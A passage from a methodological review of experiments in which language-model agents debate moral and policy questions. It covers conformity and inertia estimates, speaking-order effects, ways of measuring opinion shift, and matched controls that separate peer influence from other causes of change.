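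The pattern reversed when the models replied in sequence. Almost 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, but only 40% did when the order was switched. Since the two models agreed 66% of the time without seeing each other's replies, GPT-4.1 was evidently following Claude, while Claude may even have been moving away from GPT-4.1. When Gemini spoke second, about 90% of debates also ended in agreement in the first round.

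Speaking order also mattered in groups of three. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of the dilemmas ended with the author cleared and the other party blamed. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

### A model of inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarised these patterns with a statistical model that gives every possible verdict a score:

score of a verdict = *θ* + *φ* + *α* × (1 if it was the agent's own last verdict, otherwise 0) + *γ*₁ × (peers' verdicts for it in earlier rounds) + *γ*₂ × (peers' verdicts for it so far in this round)

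- *θ* is the language model's general preference for that verdict.
- *φ* is the effect of the particular dilemma, since some authors behave worse than others.
- *α* is inertia, the extra score a verdict gets because the agent gave it last time.
- *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ measure conformity, the extra score for each peer who has given that verdict, in earlier rounds and in the current round respectively.

A verdict's probability is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all verdicts, as with word probabilities at a temperature of 1.

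Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, with equal baselines, and no peer verdicts from earlier rounds. An agent's last verdict was "at fault", and one peer has just said "not at fault". "At fault" scores *α* (inertia) and "not at fault" scores *γ*₂ (conformity), so the chance of switching is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*α* − *γ*₂)). For GPT-4.1, with an inertia of 2.12 and a conformity of 2.22, this is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.10)), or about 52%. For Claude it is 19%, and for Gemini 65%.

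The table compares this case with two others, calculated from the same estimates. In one, the agent has seen no peer verdict. In the other, the peer said "not at fault" in the previous round, as in a simultaneous debate.

| | Inertia (*α*) | Conformity, earlier rounds (*γ*₁) | Conformity, this round (*γ*₂) | Switch with no peer verdict | Switch if the peer spoke last round | Switch if the peer has just spoken |
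|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 2.22 | 11% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.48 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 19% | 25% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.65 | 27% | 26% | 65% |

A peer's verdict raises GPT-4.1's chance of switching by about 3 percentage points if it came in the previous round, but by about 42 if it came in the current one. GPT-4.1 can therefore be called "stubborn" or "compliant" only under a particular protocol. This dependence on the protocol also appears in the first round, when a second speaker has no earlier verdict of its own to repeat.

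These percentages depend on the form of the statistical model. A version that also lets inertia and conformity reinforce each other fits the data better and gives 57%, 26% and 72% for the main example, but the ranking stays the same. A deeper limitation is that every message contained both a verdict and an explanation. The conformity terms count verdicts, so they cannot show whether an agent followed the verdict or found the explanation convincing.

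The pattern also varies across models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an inertia of 2.29 and a same-round conformity of −0.70, meaning a peer's verdict made it less likely to give that verdict. Llama 3.1 8B revised its verdicts most often, at 45%, yet failed to reach agreement about twice as often as the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once and describe their three main models as already outdated by newer ones that reason before answering. The numbers can't be assumed to hold for current models, but the reason for testing both protocols still applies.

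### Agreement on values

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also examined whether agents that agreed on a verdict gave similar reasons. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. To compare two explanations, the researchers divided the number of values found in both by the number found in at least one. Two explanations with five values each, three of them shared, would score 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43.

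In simultaneous debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, this similarity rose from 0.27 to 0.42 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and from 0.35 to 0.45 for GPT-4.1 and Claude. It rose much less in debates that never reached agreement. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty after changing their verdicts.

This does not show that shared values produced the agreement. An agent that has just decided to clear the author needs reasons, and it can take them from its opponent's message. The labels are also approximate, since a human annotator's choices had a similarity of only 0.53 with Gemini's on 100 explanations.

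### Reducing the effect of speaking order

First speakers have an advantage on factual questions too. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one take turns speaking for four rounds. On questions where the two sides' independent answers differed and the group adopted one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Persona instructions that made the stronger model less agreeable when it spoke last raised its share by about 10 points, and instructions that made it more agreeable lowered it by 11.

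Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that speaking order did not significantly affect consensus. A likely reason is that both agents had rated the dispute before either read the other's argument, so the second speaker already had a position. Collecting an independent answer from each agent first, and keeping it in that agent's context, may weaken the first speaker's advantage. Researchers can also randomise the order in every round, as Jang and colleagues did with groups of six, three on each side.

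When agents reply simultaneously, none speaks first, but the program still has to list their messages in some order. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which viewpoints placed later in the prompt had more influence, so it makes sense to shuffle the list.

What agents know about each other can also affect their answers. In the groups run by Baltaji and colleagues, the first speaker often gave a different answer than it had given privately, before any other agent had spoken, apparently because the prompt named the other nationalities present. Fadel and colleagues avoided this by identifying agents only by number and sharing their reasoning but not their roles, ratings or confidence.

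### The stated goal

In their standard prompt, Sachdeva and van Nuenen told agents that finding "the correct verdict" was the top priority and warned them against switching just to reach consensus. "Correct" is an odd word for disputes chosen because people disagree about them, but removing the whole section on goals did not change how often agents revised their verdicts, while two other versions of the prompt did.

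| Simultaneous debates that never reached agreement | Standard prompt | Consensus as important as correctness | Convincing the opponent comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |

When consensus had equal priority, all three models revised their verdicts more often. GPT-4.1's revision rate rose most sharply but remained the lowest. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that agreement did not become more common, but their own figures show that it did in both pairs that included GPT-4.1. When the goal was to convince the opponent, agents revised less and agreed less.

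This last result seems to contradict Baltaji and colleagues, whose agents held their views less consistently when told to defend them. But the two studies used different models and measurements. Sachdeva and van Nuenen recorded the verdicts agents announced during the debate, when conceding would go against an instruction to win. Baltaji and colleagues compared agents' private answers before and after the debate. An instruction to argue hard could keep an agent's public view steady without having the same effect on its private one.

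A prompt can also change the reasons agents give without much changing how the debate proceeds. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked for more emphasis on empathy, the share of GPT-4.1's messages that invoked it in debates with Claude rose from 26% to 49%. The number of rounds and how often the agents revised their positions stayed broadly similar.

Telling an agent that it is in a debate can change its starting view. In debates with Claude, Gemini cleared the dilemma's author and blamed the other party in 52% of its first-round verdicts, before it had read any of Claude's messages. It did so in only about 27% when it judged the same dilemmas alone. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed far less. The solo prompt also differed in format and length, so the mention of a debate may not explain the whole gap. Researchers should collect the "before" and "after" answers under the same general instructions, or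 they may mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of discussion.

### How many rounds, and when to stop

Agents' views change most in the early rounds. Fadel and colleagues ran ten rounds and found that the variance of views had halved by round 2.8 on average. Between 62% and 69% of the total fall occurred by round 2, depending on which agents could read each other. On factual questions, Xu and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy largely levelled off by round 4. Longer debates may also harden positions. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the probability the model gave its chosen rating typically rose from about 76% to 99% by the end, whether or not the rating had changed.

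The limit on rounds can change a study's results. In one of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's examples, three agents judged a man who refused to spend his savings on a Disneyland trip with his girlfriend. Claude and GPT-4.1 blamed neither person in every round. Gemini blamed the girlfriend for two rounds, then both of them, and finally neither. The study allowed four rounds and so recorded a consensus, but it would have recorded a failure to agree if it had stopped after three.

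Stopping a debate as soon as the agents agree can inflate the consensus rate, because it counts agreements that might not have lasted another round. Two agents that each pick one of two verdicts by tossing a coin in every round have a 50% chance of matching in round 1, but a 94% chance of matching at least once in four rounds. Stopping at the first match would therefore produce a consensus rate of about 94%, even though the agents had no influence on each other.

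Letting the agents decide when to stop is even riskier. Baltaji and colleagues allowed any agent to end the discussion, and in the Ukraine example the Italian agent ended it before the Slovak agent had contributed. Using a fixed number of rounds, with a private answer from every agent after each one, requires more model calls, but it lets the researcher see whether an agreement lasts and what a shorter debate would have shown.

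## Measuring an agent's view and how far it moves

To compare an agent's views before and after a discussion, a researcher needs a fixed way of turning its responses into data. The agent can rate a statement, pick one of a few options, or report how much it agrees with the last message. Another model can score what the agent wrote, or the researcher can read the probabilities the agent's underlying model gives to each possible answer.

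The table applies these five instruments to Margaret, the hospice nurse from the euthanasia example. Her ratings come from that example, and all the entries are invented.

| Instrument | What the researcher records | Margaret before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical self-rating | A point on a scale from 1 to 6 | 2, then 4 |
| Forced choice | One of two options | "Oppose", then "support" |
| Stance read from text | Another model's score for her messages | Opposed, then mildly opposed |
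| Self-reported agreement | How far she agrees with Daniel's last message | "Leaning agree" (asked only afterwards) |
| Token probabilities | The probability of "support" as her next word | 10%, then 55% |

The rating, the forced choice and the probabilities all indicate a switch, but the score for her messages does not. Her agreement with Daniel's message does not show her view on legalisation.

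### Ratings and forced choices

Ratings and forced choices are easy to compare across agents and rounds, but a model may respond to the layout of a question as well as its content. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gives an extreme example from the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which counts as substantially authoritarian. The smallest model in the study scored exactly what the study's design predicts for a model that ignores the questions' content.

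Reversing the order of the answer options can also change a model's answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gave versions of a small model, Phi-3-mini, survey questions with the options in both orders. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the averages for the two orders differed by about 0.20, or one step on a six-point scale. The effect was smaller in *Stance Drift* (2026), where reversing the options changed the summary score from 0.570 to 0.584. Because the effect varies between set-ups, researchers need to test the model they plan to use.

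A constant bias distorts a measured opinion shift less than it distorts a single rating, because it cancels out when the researcher subtracts the first answer from the second. The bias cancels only if the agent sees the options in the same order both times. A sensible design reverses the scale for half the agents and keeps each agent's order fixed throughout. Option letters can also bias answers, since a model may choose "A" more often whatever it stands for. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) used both pairings of the letters A and B with "favor" and "oppose".

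The wording of a statement can cause acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against phrases such as "don't you agree", because a reply of "yes" is ambiguous. To check for acquiescence, a researcher can ask some agents about "Euthanasia should be legal" and others about "Euthanasia should be illegal". If discussion moves both groups towards "agree", the agents have probably become more agreeable without moving towards either side.

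### Reading a view from text

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects open text alongside ratings on a five-point scale, because open text avoids the agree/disagree format and is closer to how people normally use chat systems. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) never ask agents for numbers, because the agents would then be measuring themselves. Each of their 30 agents rewrote a short opinion every round. After each run, a model from a different family scored the opinions from −1 (full rejection of a claim) to +1 (full acceptance).

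Scoring the text after the discussion cannot influence what agents say, and other researchers can repeat the scoring with a different model. Nasim and Fay scored the opinions in batches of 20 and added two texts of known stance to each batch. If the model scored those two incorrectly, they ran the batch again or marked it as missing. They also treated unreadable opinions as missing, because coding them as zero would have made agents appear to move towards the centre.

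The scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the attitudes that Nasim and Fay had assigned at the start. A second model's scores for 320 opinions had a correlation of 0.93 with the first model's. But the second model was a larger one from the same family, so the two may make the same errors, and nobody compared their scores with human judgements.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compared its stance scores with human ratings of 100 messages about climate change and found only a moderate correlation. The scores were reliable for messages that people rated as most accepting of human-caused warming, but noisier for sceptical ones. If a group moves from scepticism to acceptance, its scores will bunch together partly because the scoring model makes smaller errors on the later messages, which can be mistaken for convergence in the agents' views.

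Written opinions can also hide differences between agents. When Nasim and Fay let agents choose their own opening opinions in a pilot, every agent hedged and every opinion scored 0.00. Forcing the agents to pick a side might have produced some disagreement, but the question itself could have created it.

An agent may not argue the side it was assigned, so researchers need to read its messages to see which side it took. Nasim and Fay told one agent to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but in 97% of its messages it argued that the claim was false.

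### Token probabilities

If an agent gives "support" a probability of 55% and "oppose" 45%, then at a temperature of 1 it will answer differently on two surveys about half the time, even if its view hasn't changed. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this random variation. It also detects movements that don't change the agent's most likely answer, such as a fall from 90% to 60%.

Batra and colleagues express this movement as a margin:

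*m* = log *p*(*Y*) − log *p*(*X*)

Here *X* is the agent's previous answer and *Y* is the answer of another agent that disagrees. If *X* has a probability of 60% and *Y* has a probability of 30%, the margin is −0.69. If the probabilities swap, the margin becomes +0.69. A margin of zero means the agent is equally likely to give either answer.

These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and the order and labels of the options can still affect them. They also usually reflect the answer a model would give immediately, without reasoning. Qian measured Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities when it had seen only the question. On average, the model gave 45.9% to the option it chose in its full written answer. Token probabilities come from asking the question under different conditions, so they are not a purer version of the agent's stated view.

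### Keeping survey answers out of the conversation

The probability of Qwen's chosen option had risen from 45.9% to 93.0% by its next reading, when its written answer was in the context. For another model, Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes these jumps simply to the agent having stated an answer. But the context by then also held the agent's reasons and some of the discussion, so stating an answer may not explain the whole increase.

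Batra and colleagues found a related effect when they relabelled another agent's message as the reader's own earlier response. This multiplied the odds that the reader would give the answer in that message by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. A survey answer left in an agent's context could likewise commit the agent to that answer, and if other agents could read it, it would become another message in the debate. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking the survey question in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy.

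Keeping the first answer in an agent's memory makes sense when the agent stands in for a person, who would also remember it. Chuang and colleagues, for example, include each participant's initial rating and explanation in the memory of the agent that represents them. A study should report whether its agents could see their first answers, because agents that can may change them less.

### Shift, switch and spread

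Different ways of summarising agents' answers can support different conclusions. In this invented example, four agents answer on the six-point scale from DEBATE, coded from −2.5 (certainly disagree) to +2.5 (certainly agree) in steps of one. Zero, the boundary between disagreeing and agreeing, is not an available answer.

| Agent | Before | After | Opinion shift | Different option? | Different side? |
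|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 | Yes | No |
| Ben | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | No | No |
| Dev | +2.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 | Yes | No |

The mean shift is the average of the four shifts with their signs included. The mean absolute shift ignores the signs. The standard deviation, which measures spread, is the square root of the variance. At the start, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is √[(6.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 6.25) ÷ 4] = 1.80. At the end, the mean is +0.5 and the standard deviation is √[(1 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4] = 0.71.

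| Measure | Result | What it would suggest on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | +0.5 | The group became slightly more favourable |
| Mean absolute shift | 1.0 | Agents moved by a full step on average |
| Standard deviation | 1.80 to 0.71 | The group's views came much closer together |
| Agents that changed sides | 1 in 4 | Most agents kept their position |
| Agents that chose a different option | 3 in 4 | Most agents changed their answer |

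Every entry is correct, but none fully describes the group. Ana moved furthest but did not change sides, while Ben changed sides by moving one step. Ben may have been undecided, since a scale with no midpoint forces an undecided agent to pick a side. A count of "switches" is therefore ambiguous unless the study specifies whether a switch is any change of option or only a change of side.

Mean shift can hide large movements in opposite directions. Dev's move, for example, partly offsets Ana's and Ben's. Mean absolute shift avoids this problem, but it includes random variation. An agent that picks at random between two neighbouring answers will have an average absolute shift of 0.5 even if no one influences it. Standard deviation doesn't show where a group ended up, because it is zero whether all four agents finish at −2.5 or at +2.5.

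The choice of formula also affects how large a change looks. In the example, the standard deviation falls by 61%, but the variance falls by 85%. Some software divides by three instead of four when calculating the spread of four answers, which would give standard deviations of 2.08 and 0.82. The absolute fall would then be larger, but the percentage fall would be the same.

Nasim and Fay's results show why studies should report both direction and spread. In runs without campaign messages, the agents' average stance moved by between −0.15 and +0.15, depending on the claim. Variance fell by 29% to 45% on all eight claims (about 16% to 26% in standard deviation), and the size of the fall was unrelated to the movement of the average. Chuang and colleagues also publish the share of agents that moved from each starting answer to each final one, which gives much more detail than any single summary.

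### Qian's five measurements of one set of debates

Qian applied several measures to the same debates, which covered 50 opinion questions. Groups of two or three agents used copies of one model (GPT-5.6 Terra), three related models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol), or models from different developers (Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling). Each agent first chose an option independently and explained its position. The agents then replied to one another, for four turns in groups of two and five turns in groups of three.

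Qian assigned a tone to each turn. Friendly instructions told the agent to look for common ground, and hostile ones told it to stress-test every position and avoid agreeing without good reason. Neutral turns had no tone instruction. The agent produced a reply, a label for how far it agreed with the message it was answering, its current option and a statement of its position. Other agents saw only the reply.

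**Reported agreement.** Qian's first measure is the agreement label, which ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Tone greatly affected this label. Across all groups, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies but only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. The table gives the figures for groups of two.

| Replies labelled "strongly agree" | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
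|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| Related models | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% |
| Different developers | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% |

Hostile instructions mostly led copies of the same model to qualify their agreement, with 71.3% of their replies labelled "leaning agree". Models from different developers chose "leaning disagree" in 43.7% of hostile replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of the same model. Agents reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

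These labels describe agreement with a message, which can differ from agreement on the question, so a "strongly agree" label need not mean that an agent has changed position. In one debate, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Following a hostile instruction, Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons but labelled its reply "strongly agree" because the reply supported Inkling's conclusion.

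To test whether the agents' labels matched what they wrote, Qian had Gemini 3.8 Flash label a sample of replies without seeing the agents' labels or the tone instructions. Its labels matched the agents' in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). So tone affected the replies as well as the labels.

The judge and the agents differed mainly on qualified replies. The judge confirmed at least 97.5% of "strongly agree" labels, but it classified 19.1% to 27.7% of "leaning agree" replies as strong agreement. Qian checked the judge on 50 replies, most of them from these harder middle categories. A second model agreed with the judge on 44 of them, and one human author agreed on 43. These results are reassuring, though the human check was small.

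**Changes during the debate.** Agents changed their answers far less than their tone. In pairs, they switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of the sampled turns. Most switches came when an agent strongly agreed with the other's objection. Agents that did so switched every time when the pair used the same model or related models, and 55% of the time when the models came from different developers, though each figure comes from 20 or fewer turns. Agents that continued to disagree after an objection switched in at most 3.1% of cases.

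Even a genuine change of answer can reflect only a small change in view. Asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, Terra first chose "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that the question was really about whether same-sex relationships and gay people's place in society are legitimate, and Terra changed its answer to "morally acceptable". Terra had rejected moral condemnation throughout, so the change was mainly in how it read the options.

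**Changes in probability.** Qian also used token probabilities, which were available for two of the models, to look for shifts too small to make an agent switch options. Before each sampled turn, Qian sent the model a separate request, with reasoning turned off, for a single option letter. Between turns, the average probability of the option the agent already held rose from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling. After an objection, it rose by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 for Inkling.

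In another test, the agent rated how far it still endorsed its own earlier statement, on a scale from 1 to 7. One version of the prompt contained the other agent's argument, while a second version replaced it with a sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated until it was about as long. Qian multiplied each rating by its probability and added the results, so an agent with an 80% chance of answering 7 and a 20% chance of answering 6 would score 6.8.

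When both agents leaned towards disagreement, the argument lowered Qwen's score from 6.74 to 5.81, but Inkling's only from 6.97 to 6.84. Qwen kept its option but endorsed the exact statement it had written, including the reasons, less strongly. Recording only the options would have missed this shift, and measuring only endorsement could have made it look like a change of side.

Agents kept their original option from the start of a debate to the end in more than 90% of comparisons. This is probably partly because they had little to disagree about, since even without a tone instruction they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered.

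Qian tested this possibility by privately telling one agent to oppose the other's conclusion. The share of recipients that reported leaning disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share that switched options rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. This is good evidence that argument rarely changed these models' answers. But the results come from only 50 questions, with many related replies to each, and Qian gives no margins of error. The much smaller models in MAD Bench became unanimous far more readily, so the same stability may not hold elsewhere.

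### Private and written answers in MAD Bench

Batra and colleagues compared agents' written answers with their private answers on MAD Bench, the mixed set of factual, moral and safety questions. Agents end each response with the words "final answer" and an option letter in brackets. To find an agent's private answer, the program adds "final answer" and an opening bracket to the agent's context, reads the probability of each option letter, and takes the most likely one. The program can do this before the agent has written any reasoning.

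In debates on public policy and moral trade-offs, Qwen3.5-9B's private answers changed 15 to 20 percentage points more often than its written ones. Much of this private movement seems to happen without any influence from other agents. On the same kinds of question, private answers changed up to 19 points more often in matched controls, where agents did not read each other's messages, than in debates. The gap between private and written answers therefore does not by itself show that agents are persuaded more often than their written answers suggest.

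The two answers differ in timing as well as privacy. An agent gives its written answer after reasoning, while the read-out can capture its answer before that reasoning begins. An agent could lean towards a new answer just after reading a message, then return to its old one while reasoning. That would produce the same gap without any concealment. Batra and colleagues report the gap for only one small model, with no margins of error.

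In DEBATE, "private" instead refers to a rating the agent gives after the discussion, while a separate model scores its public posts. In groups using Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation of private ratings fell by 0.34, compared with 0.18 for public posts. Here too, the two measures differ in method as well as privacy, so the gap can't be attributed to privacy alone. To isolate the effect of privacy, a researcher could ask the same question twice in the same format, allow the same amount of reasoning, and change only whether the agent is told that others will see its answer.

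## Separating the influence of other agents from other causes of change

When Margaret's opinion moves from 2 to 4 after she talks with Daniel, even a perfect measurement can confirm only that it changed. To learn whether Daniel's messages caused the change, a researcher has to run her again with part of the original setup removed. The table pairs each possible cause of a change with a run that isolates it.

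| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Send the identical request again |
| Being asked again | Show the agent its first answer and repeat the question, with no discussion |
| Further reasoning | Give the agent as many turns as in the debate, but hide the other agents' messages |
| The agent's own earlier text | Ask the survey question with the agent's own messages removed from the transcript |
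| Pull towards the default view | Ask the model without a persona, and start the same question from opposite sides |
| A habit of agreeing with the prompt | Ask about a statement and about its negation |
| Other agents | Run the full discussion, then subtract the change that occurs when their messages are hidden |

The subtraction in the last row gives the peer effect only if the two runs are otherwise identical, including in the wording of the request. In one test for *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, GPT-4o could see its previous answer to an exam question. It changed that answer 8.8% of the time when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. If only the debate prompt included the word "reconsider", the comparison could show a peer effect of about eight points even if peers had no influence.

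Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove random variation, although in theory it should. When Jang and colleagues repeated survey requests at that setting, between 5% and 30% of answers changed, depending on the model.

### Debates and sealed monologues

Jang and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, compared debates with matched controls on policy questions. Each question offered two positions from a Korean national survey, such as helping families through tax benefits or through cash. The agents had Korean personas with life stories. Six agents debated together, three on each side according to a private survey they took beforehand. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole transcript and spoke once, in random order. The agents then took the survey again. Their survey answers never entered the conversation.

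In the matched control, called a sealed monologue, the same agents wrote the same number of messages but saw only their own. In a second control, called the re-ask, they wrote no messages and answered the survey three more times.

Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides in the debates, but this alone does not show how much they persuaded each other, because agents changed sides almost as often in the sealed monologues. By model, the rates were 41% to 50% in debates and 39% to 44% in monologues. The re-ask changed 16% of the main model's answers and left the rooms close to an even split, so random variation alone does not explain why most rooms drifted to one side.

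The table shows the average number of agents, out of six, that held the first-named position after three rounds with the main model, GPT-6-sol. Every room started with three agents holding that position.

| Choice | Debate | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger environmental enforcement or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapting to climate change or expanding renewable energy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
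| Renewable energy technology or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare support or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier housing loans or more homes set aside for families | 5.70 | 5.55 |

For five of the six models, the 90% interval for the average difference between debate and monologue in the number of agents ending on the first-named position stayed within half an agent of zero. The exception was Qwen-3.8-flash, whose debates ended with 0.16 to 0.68 more agents on that position than its monologues did.

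### What one room can and cannot show

The number of agents holding each position can stay the same while individual agents end up with different positions. In a hypothetical experiment, three agents start with position A and three with position B. The researcher runs one debate and two monologues in which agents can't see each other's messages.

| Agent | Start | Debate | Monologue | Monologue, second run |
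|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A | A |
| 3 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | A | A | B |
| 5 | B | A | B | A |
| 6 | B | B | A | A |
| Total on A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The group went from 3–3 to 5–1 every time, with or without discussion, so the discussion did not change the total.

Individual agents are harder to judge. Agent 5 switched sides in the debate but not in the first monologue, and agent 6 did the reverse. The other agents may have persuaded agent 5 to switch and agent 6 not to, but random variation is enough to explain the difference. Two agents also ended the second monologue on a different side from the first, and nobody could have influenced them there. Agent 4 switched in the debate and in one of the monologues, so even if it had thanked agent 2 for a convincing argument, the researcher couldn't conclude that it needed the argument to switch.

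If the two monologues had matched exactly, that would have been some evidence that the discussion moved agents 5 and 6 in opposite directions. A single room could not settle the question, so Jang and colleagues made this comparison across all their rooms. With GPT-6-sol, the final totals differed between debate and monologue by 0.32 agents per room more than they differed between two runs of the monologue. Individual agents' final answers differed 4.6 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 7.3. So the other agents had an effect, but it was far smaller than the raw switch rate suggests.

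The effect may be larger on questions that divide the model. On the enforcement question, the extra difference was 1.2 agents per room. On each of the other six, at least 79% of the personas had chosen the same side before any discussion. Most of those rooms ended near unanimity with or without debate, which left other agents little to change. One divisive question is not enough for a reliable estimate, so researchers who want to measure peer effects should use more.

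A matched control in which an agent reasons alone can't rule out that other agents influenced it during the debate. The agent might switch in the debate because of another agent's argument and in the monologue because of its own reasoning, if either is enough by itself. The comparison measures how much the outcome depends on access to other agents' messages.

Reading the transcripts would not have revealed any of this. According to two AI judges, the share of messages that responded to a specific earlier point rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the third. The judges rated the reasoning in the monologues at least as highly as that in the debates.

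### Restating the starting position

In the standard debates, the agents never saw their own first survey answers. An agent recorded as supporting cash payments could argue for tax benefits in its first message, and the study would count this as a switch even though the agent's recorded position was not in its context.

In some rooms, Jang and colleagues added the line "You support the … side" to each agent's first speaking prompt, filling in the agent's survey answer. Later prompts did not repeat the line. They also surveyed the agents in these rooms a second time, with each agent's own messages removed from the transcript.

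| Agents that changed sides | Position not stated | Position restated | Restated, own messages hidden from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 48% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-6-luna | 49% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 44% | 5% | 32% |

One line sharply reduced movement in all the models and nearly stopped it in some. Having agents argue their side in an opening message reduced movement about as much. The last column suggests that the line works mainly through what the agent writes afterward, since movement returned when the agent's own messages were removed, although only partly in GPT-6-sol.

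A separate experiment with GPT-6-sol checked whether removing any supportive text would do the same. Agents argued for an assigned side in an opening message, and none left that side. Hiding the messages of another agent on the same side had no effect, but hiding the agent's own messages brought movement back to 47%.

Jang and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. An agent might be keeping its answers consistent with its earlier text, or its own arguments might be persuading it. It might also read "You support" as an order, in which case the low switch rate would reflect obedience to the prompt. When researchers omit this line, many agents drift away from positions they never saw, but including it may leave agents unable to change position at all.

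### A statistical model of four influences

Matched controls require extra runs. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) instead estimated several influences at once from the discussions themselves. In each discussion, two agents running on the same model discussed one of 12 statements, such as "Abortions should be legal", for five rounds. Each agent received a starting view between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree) as a short monologue the model had written in character. The researchers ran 25 discussions for every combination of starting views. After each round, they used token probabilities to measure the agents' views on the statement and on its negation.

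Their equation predicts how far an agent's view will move in the next round:

expected shift = *w*₁ × (partner's view − own view) + *w*₂ × (attractor − own view) + *w*₃ × (2 − own view) + *w*₄ × (opening view − own view)

- *w*₁ is the interaction effect, a pull towards the partner's current view.
- *w*₂ is topic bias, a pull towards a fixed point for each topic, the attractor, which usually lies near the model's default view.
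- *w*₃ is agreement bias, a pull towards "strongly agree" whatever the statement is.
- *w*₄ is anchoring bias, a pull towards the view that the first speaker started with. It applies only to the second speaker.

Each weight decays as exp(−*t*/τ), where *t* is the round number, starting at zero, and each influence has its own τ. Random noise accounts for the rest of the shift.

Suppose the second speaker is at −1 on legal abortion, the first speaker is at +1, and the attractor is at +1.5. With invented weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05, the four terms are 0.40, 0.75, 0.30 and −0.10. The second speaker therefore moves by 1.35, to +0.35. Because this move is towards the first speaker, someone comparing only the positions before and after would attribute the whole shift to the first speaker, although interaction accounted for only 0.40.

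Negating the statement helps to separate agreement bias from the other influences. On "Abortions should not be legal", the two agents' views and the attractor all change sign, but agreement bias still pulls towards +2. The agent starts at +1 and moves by −0.95. Its shift towards legalisation is 0.40 smaller than with the original statement, and only agreement bias can produce this difference.

The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of plausible values for each weight and uses the data to narrow that range. Brockers and colleagues tested it on artificial data with known weights, and it recovered them. The results for real discussions varied a good deal by model.

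| Model | Larger influence | Agreement bias | Anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Topic bias | Strong, close to topic bias | Negative |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Topic bias | Negative | Negative |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Topic bias | Moderate | Negative |
| DolphinMixtral | Topic bias | Moderate and long-lasting | Near zero |
| GPT-4o-mini | Interaction, by a little | Near zero | Negative |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Interaction, by a little | Near zero | Slightly negative |

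In all six models, topic bias on its own explained more of the variation in shifts than any other term. Anchoring explained very little. Interaction was relatively more important in GPT-4o-mini and Grok. But agents using these models also moved the least, so this partly reflects weak biases and does not mean that their partners were especially persuasive.

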